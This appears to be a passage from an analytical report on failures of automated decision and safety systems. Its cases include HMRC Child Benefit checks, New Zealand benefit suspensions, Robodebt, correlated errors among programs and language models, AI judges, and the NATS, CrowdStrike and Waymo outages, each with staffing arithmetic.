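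The lack of experienced staff explains only part of the harm. Running the PAYE check first would probably have spared no more than about 5,300 people. The other 8,829 would still have lost their payments while they proved their eligibility. Even in the pilot, when experienced staff did the check first, 39% of the people whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible.

Most of the harm came from stopping payments before asking claimants, and waiting would have cost little. If each of the 9,010 ineligible families had two children, paying them all for another month would have cost about £1.8 million at 2026–27 rates, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates the first rollout saved.

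### The repair and the second rollout

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. According to the Treasury's answer, it decided on 29 October to restore the PAYE check for all cases and finished checking existing cases on 14 November. It trained the new staff to do a simplified version of the check and automatically restored 5,327 payments. Since the staff learned the simplified check in about two weeks, HMRC could probably have taught it to them before the rollout by delaying it briefly.

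HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries into people it found eligible by mid-November and 93% by the end of December. It could not tell the National Audit Office how long, on average, these people had gone without money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, or about £63 each. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, so the low total is a poor measure of the harm, although HMRC points to it as a sign that few people were badly affected.

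Dropping the early check did not save much staff time either. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls from these claimants between August and February. If each call took 10 minutes, the calls took about 3,750 hours in total. A 10-minute PAYE check on every case would have taken 3,970 hours. Many people would have called anyway, but HMRC still had to do the checks in addition to handling the calls.

The £60 million saving was less than half the £128 million HMRC had expected for the first year, mainly because it completed fewer enquiries than planned. HMRC still expects long-term savings to be about the same as its earlier estimate of £366 million over five years, but it has not yet worked out what the repairs cost. It originally estimated a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, so it could spend much more on staff and still save money overall.

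The second rollout began in March 2026 with several changes:

- claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments, and another month before it makes a final decision;
- staff do the PAYE check first, and the travel data now include ferries and Channel Tunnel trains;
- HMRC removes people who travelled from Northern Ireland to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence;
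- the first form has at most 18 questions, and claimants send two kinds of evidence instead of four.

HMRC also limited the number of new enquiries to what its staff could handle. At first it opened only 50 a week, while a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. HMRC raised the number to 100 a week in the second half of April. At that rate, it would take a year to open as many enquiries as it did in one week of October. HMRC plans to increase the number as it brings in experienced compliance officers. The National Audit Office recommends that when HMRC cannot staff a project as planned, it should reassess the risks, costs and benefits before deciding whether to go ahead.

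### Replies that waited in New Zealand

In March 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began checks on about 330,000 people a year under a law that Parliament had passed urgently in 2025. People who receive payments such as the Disability Allowance or the Accommodation Supplement must confirm their income, household and other circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. The ministry's *Appendix 1*, a design document from early 2025, sets out which steps the ministry meant to automate.

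| What the person does | What happens next | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that nothing has changed | The payment continues at the same rate | Software |
| Does not reply | The payment stops on the review date | Software |
| Reports a change | Someone updates the record | Staff |
| Says she cannot reply in time | Someone decides whether to extend the deadline or exempt her | Staff |

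The system may have changed before the ministry launched it, but the events of 2026 fit this design. A ministry manager quoted in the Otago Daily Times' *People missed out on benefit payments after second MSD error* said staff had not fully processed some responses before the deadline, so some people lost payments "despite people providing the information we requested". Staff had to process a reply to keep a payment going, but the deadline applied whether or not they had finished, so an unprocessed reply had the same effect as no reply.

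The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) attributes the problem to a poor forecast. The ministry had expected a third of the people who replied to report a change, but about 80% did, so staff had 2.4 times as many changes to process as forecast. A team that would have been busy 85% of the time under the forecast would have had about twice as much work as it could do.

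Such a backlog can quickly affect people. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 people reply each week, and staff expect 333 of them to report changes and can process 400. If 800 report changes, the backlog grows by 400 a week. After four weeks it holds 1,600 replies, and a new reply has to wait four weeks. The ministry's design gave people at least 20 working days' notice, which is also four weeks. From then on, even someone who replied on the day the notice arrived could lose her payment.

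Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, a critical account of the ministry's review, reports that about 46% of people replied online, fewer than the ministry had expected, and that a routine software update disrupted the emails telling people they had a letter to read. More people then contacted staff directly, which added to the workload when staff were already behind.

Because of the backlog, the ministry suspended payments to 2,460 people on main benefits, who received an average of NZ$390 in arrears, and to 11,990 people on supplementary assistance, who received an average of NZ$140. Some people were in both groups, so the numbers can't be added together. Some lost nothing because staff lifted the suspension before their next payment was due. The ministry cleared the backlog in mid-August.

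To find out who had lost money, staff had to read about 51,000 individual client files. At 10 minutes each, that would take 8,500 hours, or more than a year's work for six people.

In *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis*, New Zealand's opposition Labour Party also blames staff cuts, saying that the root cause was the government's "rushed law-making" and the loss of up to 700 jobs at the ministry. Having fewer staff would certainly make it harder to cope with a bad forecast. But Labour does not show how many of those jobs would have involved processing the replies, and the ministry's statement does not mention job cuts. A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 2.4 could have overwhelmed the team even without the cuts.

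### Winter payments and the warning of 30 April

A second error, with a different cause, affected even more people. New Zealand pensioners normally receive the Winter Energy Payment, a seasonal payment, automatically. The ministry had not intended the new checks to affect it for people on New Zealand Superannuation (the state pension) or the Veteran's Pension, but nobody wrote that exception into the law. When 16,270 of these pensioners did not complete the check for another payment, such as the Disability Allowance, their winter payment stopped too. According to Waatea News, the most that pensioners received in arrears was $468.21 for those with a dependent child, $418 for other couples and $301.06 for other single people.

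More caseworkers would not have prevented this error, because a caseworker who checked one of these suspensions against the law would have found it correct. Someone had to question the rule itself, as with the back-payment rule in the earlier example.

The two errors could also affect the same person. The Spinoff's *MSD told thousands food was ‘not an essential need’* describes Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner who lost both his winter payment and his Disability Allowance. In late July he received a letter saying his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances, although he had already visited his local service centre.

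On 30 April 2026, two days after the season's winter payments began, a member of staff asked why the payment had stopped for people going through the new checks. Waatea News reported that more questions came from staff, clients and MPs' offices over the next three months. The ministry answered that the system was working as the law intended. It treated each query as a separate case and did not ask whether the law matched the policy. Senior leaders did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August, 105 days after the first warning.

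The Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment* reports that the ministry had restored and backdated all the winter payments by that Saturday morning, two days after the error was recognised. By the ministry's first count, the error had affected 14,862 people between 1 May and 7 August. Most of them would probably have kept their payments if the first query had reached someone who could change how the ministry applied the rule.

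Information about the backlog also spread slowly. The ministry says it told the minister, Louise Upston, about both problems on 13 August, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Louise Upston refuses to apologise after benefits wrongly suspended*. Five days later an MP asked her in Parliament whether delays had led to people losing benefits. She answered "No", then later "Possibly", and afterwards said she was waiting for the ministry's full report.

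HMRC had early signs of trouble too. In the week of 15 September 2025, it handled 132 calls about the Child Benefit enquiries, equal to 4% of active enquiries. Two weeks later it handled 1,131, or 13%. Around mid-October, HMRC recognised that it needed to act. The delay may be partly because it also monitored complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, which did not rise. That total covered almost seven million families, so a problem affecting about 24,000 claimants was easy to miss.

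If HMRC had decided in advance to pause and investigate once weekly calls exceeded 10% of active enquiries, it would have paused after the week of 29 September, before about 14,200 of the 23,794 suspensions. The threshold is easy to choose in hindsight, and calls were bound to rise somewhat as HMRC sent more letters. But the ratio had nearly reached 10% in mid-August, when a manager could have looked into all 85 of that week's calls in a day or two.

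A numerical trigger works only if staff record why people are calling. The first New Zealand query was a single question, so no threshold based on volume would have caught it. For cases like that, staff need a way to report that a result follows the rule but seems wrong, and the report has to go to someone who can question the rule. The ministry's review recommends closer monitoring of complaints and emerging problems after a change takes effect, independent scrutiny of workload forecasts, and an amendment to protect the winter payment.

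### Data matching and rules, not generative AI

An earlier failure in Australia combined a faulty rule with the removal of human checks. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared earnings with their annual income in tax records. When the two differed and the person did not supply payslips, the software spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for the real figures, but under Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. The government expanded the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, far more than staff could have investigated by the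 earlier method. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

None of these systems used generative AI to make decisions. HMRC and the Australian government matched records, and New Zealand's ministry applied rules and deadlines. New Zealand's system failed because payments stopped automatically while the replies waited for a person. The algorithm did not misjudge anyone's circumstances, although the Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that an opposition MP blamed "algorithmic decision-making" for the backlog. These cases therefore don't show how often AI makes mistakes.

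The staffing problem carries over to AI because an agency that uses AI to select cases for review has to predict how many cases the AI will select. In Yorke's test of a review threshold, a different set-up could raise the number of files for review from 900 to 41,000 in every 100,000. At 10 minutes per file, the work would rise from 150 hours a year to about 6,830, which would require more than five full-time reviewers.

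AI could also reduce a backlog, for instance by reading replies and entering simple changes of address. Staff would then have more time for difficult cases, though the agency would have to check a sample of the entries for errors. Whatever software it uses, the agency also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody has read by the deadline. A benefits agency can keep paying until someone has read the reply, and limit new reviews to the number staff can handle. It will then pay some ineligible people for longer, but eligible people will keep their income when staff fall behind.

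## Do different systems and checkers fail on the same cases?

An agency without enough caseworkers to review a program's decisions could have a second program check them. This helps less the more often both programs fail on the same cases. Tests since the 1980s have found that separately built systems fail on the same cases far more often than they would by chance, although a second system usually still catches some of the first one's errors.

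### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students did not communicate, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's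 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed it.

Extra versions can still be useful, but multiplying their separate failure rates does not show how often they fail together. An agency whose software gets 2% of cases wrong can measure joint failures directly. But for systems that must almost never fail, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

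### Why separately built systems share failures

Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in theory why this happens: some cases are harder than others for everybody. Let θ be the chance that a separately written version fails on a particular case, and let p be the average of θ over all cases. If two teams make their mistakes independently on any given case, both versions fail on it with probability θ². Averaged over all cases,

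P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty. It is zero only if every case is equally difficult. Otherwise the two versions fail together more often than p², the rate that independence predicts.

Suppose 10% of benefit cases are complicated, and each version gets 20% of those wrong and none of the others. Each version then has an error rate of 2%. Both are wrong on 20% × 20% of the complicated cases, which is 0.4% of all cases, or 400 in 100,000. If errors were independent across all cases, both would be wrong on only 0.04%, or 40 in 100,000. An agency that assumed independence would expect the second version to expose 98% of the first one's errors, but it would expose only 80%.

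In this example, the two teams can fail on the same cases even if they share no supplier, textbook or prejudice. Difficult cases, rather than a common origin, may therefore explain why two systems share more failures than chance would produce.

A checker doesn't have to resemble the system it checks. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a mostly theoretical paper on AI and software security, gives the more general formula. If b is the chance that the first system makes an error on a case and t is the chance that the checker misses it,

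P(error escapes) = (average of b × average of t) + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when both do badly on the same cases and negative when each does well where the other does badly. Littlewood and Miller argued that, because the covariance can be negative, deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example, a checker that never fails on complicated cases would catch all of the first version's errors, even if it failed on 20% of some other kind of case.

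Ghanem also proposes a simple test that divides the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 would mean that the system and the checker fail independently. If an automated check misses 20% of the errors that managers invent and plant but 50% of the errors the software really makes, the ratio is 2.5.

### Programs written by AI

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked each for one version in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

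Many of the failing programs had the same geometry error. They were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The students' shared faults in 1986 were also mostly in geometry, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. But the agents' models may also have learned from the same public code, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

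Using a different agent system reduced shared failures only a little. Among pairs of failing programs from the same system, 65% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs from different systems.

Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting with every group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very poor program caused 56% of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Much of the gain therefore came from outvoting that program. When two programs in a group shared a fault, they outvoted the third, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

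Part of the specification was also ambiguous, and some programs failed because they were based on a different reading of it from the reference program. Voting gives little protection when the instructions are faulty. If the rule in the benefit agency's manual is to count a back payment as monthly income, three teams that follow it correctly will produce the same false debt, and comparing their results won't reveal the error.

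The missile program is only one task. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages under three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then calculated how much of the possible benefit voting achieved:

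share of possible gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) ÷ (reliability if failures were independent − average reliability of its members)

Voting raised reliability from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. Three programs achieved 43% of the possible gain and five achieved 44%, so adding two more helped little. With three programs, the result depended mainly on whether they came from different models.

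| What varied | Share of possible gain when all three were the same | When they differed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instructions | 41% | 44% |

No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reached 98% alone, while the strongest pair reached 97%. An organisation with one good system and several mediocre ones may therefore do better using the good one alone than having them all vote.

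Faulty programs may also share more mistakes than their test results suggest. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that those that failed different tests often contained the same mistake. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on a grid's overall size and ignored how its contents were arranged.

### Agreement on right answers and on wrong ones

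High agreement between two systems may only mean that both are usually right. Two systems that each get 95% of yes-or-no cases right and err independently will agree on 90.5% of cases. Researchers have to compare the two systems' errors to find out whether they share weaknesses.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an earlier generation of AI systems failed on the same cases. It used eleven datasets on which an audit had tested commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon between 2020 and 2022. On one set of spoken commands, three systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9%. In all eleven datasets, joint failures were more common than they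 would have been with independent errors.

When a system improved, most of the errors it corrected were on cases that at least one competitor already got right. Cases that every system got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models and covers more than 350 of them. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers.

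This measure is useful when there are several ways to be wrong. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant is eligible, two systems that are both wrong always give the same answer. A benefit agency would instead need to know how often the second system is wrong when the first one is.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen independently. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were errors.

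A second simulation limited each firm to one hire and judged the results against human ratings. The firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models, even though these models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did. They did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. Greater accuracy can therefore outweigh some loss of diversity, as it can in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of hiring.

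### Do more capable models fail together more?

In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answers, even after adjusting for shared providers. Their estimates for the second leaderboard imply that when two models of average accuracy are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%. On the first leaderboard the rise is smaller, from about 40% to 45%. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues (2025), using a different measure that also adjusts for accuracy, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

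A third study, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), reached a similar result with trading decisions. It gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining part was more alike among more capable models. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance tests suggest. The remaining part may also include sensible responses to price trends or analysts' opinions, which are not errors.

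In programming, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones, which tended to make the same simple mistakes.

Flawed answer keys could explain some of the conflict. Suppose a test's answer key is wrong on 30 questions, and two models both give the true answer to all of them. The test will count 30 shared errors. If the models are weak and both get 300 other questions wrong, choosing the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance, they will appear to agree on 39% of their joint errors. If they are strong and both get only 30 others wrong, with the same rate of chance agreement, the figure will be 67%. The strong pair will seem more prone to shared mistakes, even though both pairs agree on their real errors only as often as chance predicts.

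The questions that accurate models still get wrong may also be unusual. Many probably have one plausible wrong answer that any capable system would be likely to choose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Data leakage, in which a model has seen the test during training, is less likely to be the cause of shared errors. Remembering the right answers makes models agree more on correct answers, but not on errors. Nogueira and colleagues used contest problems from 2021 that some models had probably seen, and they argue that memorisation would have made the strongest models the most alike, which is the opposite of what they found. Leakage could still create shared errors if models had memorised the same wrong solution.

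Even if more capable models share a larger proportion of their errors, they may share fewer errors in total. The table shows two hypothetical pairs of models that each answer 100,000 multiple-choice questions.

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers by each model | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Questions both get wrong | 15,000 | 3,500 |
| Questions on which both give the same wrong answer | 7,500 | 2,800 |
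| Share of one model's errors that comparing answers exposes | 75% | 44% |

The newer pair of models leaves fewer hidden errors, but comparing their answers is a weaker check than it was for the older pair. An agency that upgraded both its software and its automated check could therefore have fewer errors overall but overestimate how many of them the check would find.

Kim and colleagues studied models from 2025 or earlier, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models. Multiple-choice tests support the claim that more capable models fail together more often, but the pattern isn't a general law and may not apply to the newest systems.

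### Forecasts and misleading news

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes, taken from the public forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. It was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, so having seen the answers does not explain the correlation.

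Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors is much weaker evidence for this than it seems, because both errors in each pair are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters flip separate coins to choose between forecasts of 40% and 60%, and half of the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.96 even though their forecasts are independent. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

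Ross and colleagues simulated a market to test what happens when similar systems act on the same information. The market traded one asset, whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. While the information was accurate, similar behaviour did no harm, and the price followed the true value more closely as traders run by a language model replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

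The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68% with misleading ones, depending on the model. Each market used only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a mixture of providers would have resisted better. But each of the three models was misled when tested separately, so a mixture that read the same comments might have done little better.

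### AI systems that check other AI systems

Organisations increasingly use AI to check AI, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did with its code. An AI checker may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and marked other models against them. Each model used as a judge in this way overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, in many cases especially those from its own provider. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were mistaken. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves.

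In a hypothetical example, a judge gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and a weaker model gets 300 wrong. On 60 questions they give the same wrong answer, so the judge marks the weaker model right. On another 10, the weaker model is right and the judge marks it wrong. The weaker model's measured accuracy would be 75% instead of 70%, and the judge would miss a fifth of the weaker model's errors.

Kim and colleagues compared only finished answers. A model that checks another's reasoning for mistakes might do better or worse. An organisation could find out by having people review a sample of the answers that the checking model approved.

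### Choosing a different checker

Buying from a second provider is the easiest way to make systems differ, but the evidence that it reduces shared errors is weak. In the two leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points in one leaderboard and 2 in the other. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a shared provider. Models sold under different brands can also behave almost identically. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

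Choosing a second model by how it behaves is therefore better than choosing it by who sells it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to do this without knowing how the models work inside. They collected the responses of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common. Two texts share many patterns if compressing them together saves a lot of space compared with compressing them separately.

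Tieman and Markou then compared the models' errors on ten other tests, correcting for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. Excess agreement on wrong answers (where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum) averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086, or 48% lower, among those with the least similar. There was almost no such difference when pairs were compared by the meaning of their responses. After adjustment for capability and similarity of meaning, the relationship between text patterns and shared errors was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22), but it had the same direction in all ten tests. The researchers did not test whether an organisation that picked its checker by comparing text patterns would catch more errors.

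A checker that works by a different method may share fewer failures with the system it checks than a second language model would. Ghanem argues that fixed rules and mathematical proofs don't share a trained model's blind spots for the kinds of error they cover. The benefit agency could, for instance, block any repayment demand larger than the total it has paid the claimant. This rule would work no matter which model calculated the debt, but it would miss a false debt smaller than that total. Ghanem reports no measurement of how much such rules reduce joint failures.

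A different data source helps when the error lies in the data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that training several models on one dataset cannot in general protect people who are missing from it. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 has an unusual kind of income. A random training set of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of including no such claimant, and any number of models trained on it could make the same mistake about these claimants. With 50,000 records, the chance falls to 0.7%. This assumes the extra records are drawn at random from the whole population, so a larger dataset won't help if both datasets leave out cash wages.

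HMRC's Child Benefit pilot gives a rough measure of the benefit. The PAYE check cleared 27% of the at least 1,938 eligible families whom the travel data wrongly placed abroad. PAYE data was useful because it recorded work in the UK instead of travel, so a missing ferry trip could not affect both sources.

The remaining option is to have a person decide before seeing the software's answer. As Ghanem notes, someone who reads that answer first is no longer independent of it. Buçinca and colleagues measured over-reliance on the software, but not how often it and an unaided person fail on the same cases.

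People may share some of the software's weaknesses even when they work without it. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists assessing the same skin images were more alike in their successes and failures than the AI models were. In Spiro's study, human forecasters' average errors before the launch of ChatGPT varied across five topics much as the models' errors did. Five topics are too few to be sure, but the similarity may exist because the models learned from human writing.

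## Can people take over when a shared system fails?

When a system and its backup fail together, people have to do the work or leave it undone. This happened in UK air traffic control in 2023, on computers running CrowdStrike's security software in 2024, and in San Francisco's robotaxis in 2025. Only the robotaxi failure involved a system that uses AI to do its main job. The air traffic program followed fixed rules, and the CrowdStrike fault was an ordinary programming error.

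### A flight plan that stopped two systems

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, uses a program to extract the UK part of each flight plan and pass it to controllers. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the program received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the program looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace and chose DVL, the code for Deauville in France. But in the airline's original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the aircraft seemed to leave the UK before entering it.

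The program shut down, as designed, to avoid sending controllers a false route. The backup then ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. According to NATS (2023), both had stopped within 20 seconds.

Staff had seven terminals for typing in flight plans, which they normally used to correct the few that the program rejected. They could enter about 60 plans an hour, or one every seven minutes at each terminal, while the program handled 700 to 800 an hour at busy times. Controllers also had four hours of stored plans, but these became less accurate as flights changed, and staff had to update the plans of aircraft already in the air first. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00 and lowered the limit to 30 an hour from 13:00.

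Engineers restarted the program several times, but the same flight plan was still at the front of the queue and stopped it each time. The on-call engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site. Nobody contacted the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure, and its engineers then found a solution in about 30 minutes. The program was back in service at 14:27 and processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes. Staff processing 60 plans an hour would have needed about two days without a break to do the same work.

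NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03. Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result of the failure. The manual method kept aircraft safe, but it could not keep them on schedule. About 2,000 fewer flights than forecast used UK airspace that day, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 people, some for several days.

### An update that passed its check

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a routine update that specified which suspicious activity its Falcon program should look for. An automated check, the Content Validator, had tested the update and passed it.

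CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch between Falcon and the validator that checked its updates. The validator was written for 21 input values to compare with the update, but Falcon supplied only 20. Earlier updates accepted any value in the 21st field, so Falcon never had to read it. The July update required a particular value there, so Falcon tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

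Nobody had tested an update that set a specific condition for the 21st field. CrowdStrike says it relied on a successful test in March, earlier updates that had worked, and the validator. The validator could not catch the mismatch because it was built on the same mistaken assumption as the update.

Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair computers that had already installed it. Because Falcon loads early when Windows starts, many of them crashed at every restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start these computers in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to find its recovery key. At ten minutes per repair, an organisation with 20 technicians would need just over five eight-hour days to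 repair 5,000 computers.

CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) reports that about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again by 29 July. Its *Technical Details* notes that Linux and macOS computers did not use the faulty file, so an organisation that had some could keep part of its work going.

### Hundreds of cars asking for confirmation

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo said in a filing with the California regulator that 829 of its driverless cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and it waits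 until someone answers. So many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

The remote workers were doing a kind of selective review, because they saw only the cases in which the software had low confidence. The power cut produced such cases in many cars at the same time.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymo cars also delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The authority says that more than 1,500 cars stalled, nearly twice as many as Waymo says were in the area, so the authority may have counted some cars more than once. Waymo halted its service and resumed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). At a city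 hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. The evidence fits his description, since the cars waited for an answer as Waymo had designed them to.

| | UK air traffic control | CrowdStrike | Waymo |
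|---|---|---|---|
| What was shared | One program and one flight plan, on both main and backup systems | One update, on millions of computers | One power cut and one rule for requesting confirmation |
| Safeguard that failed | Backup system | Automated validator | Remote staff |
| Work that reached people | 700–800 flight plans an hour, of which they could enter about 60 | Repairs to many of 8.5 million computers, one at a time | Requests from up to 829 cars, and at least 63 retrievals |
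| Recovery | 6 hours for the program, 9.5 hours for normal traffic limits | About 99% in ten days | Service resumed a day later |

### Why staffing for average demand fails

Suppose a company has 1,000 robotaxis on the road. Each requests help once every two hours of driving, on average, and a remote worker spends one minute on each request. On average, about eight workers are busy at any time. If the cars make their requests independently, a team of 17 can answer more than 99% of them immediately.

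Then the power fails in an area with 300 of the cars, and these now need help after every five minutes of driving. If T is the number of minutes from a request to the end of the answer, each of the 300 cars makes one request every 5 + T minutes, and each of the other 700 makes one every 120 + T minutes. The 17 workers can answer 17 requests a minute, so the queue stops growing when

300 ÷ (5 + T) + 700 ÷ (120 + T) = 17

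The solution is T = 20, so cars in the blackout stand still for four minutes for every minute they drive. If workers answer requests in the order they arrive, a car in a part of the city that still has power also waits 20 minutes. To answer every request in about a minute, the company would need at least 56 workers.

The team of 17 is twice the average need, which is a generous margin when requests arrive independently but far too small when one event causes hundreds of cars to request help. Waymo's real staffing is somewhat more generous. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 59 in the example. But if 70 workers had been on duty during the power cut and all 829 cars had requested help at once, each worker would still have had about 12 requests to answer,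 plus any from other cities.

### Spare staff

In the example, 39 extra workers would have little to do on nearly every day of the year. NATS estimated that about 200 more staff, on duty around the clock during the busiest seven months, could do 80% of the program's work for £10.75 million a year. In its final investigation report, NATS said that keeping enough staff on standby to match the program's speed would be "impractical and uneconomic". It also told the review panel that so much typing would introduce more errors and make flying less safe. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified full manual cover.

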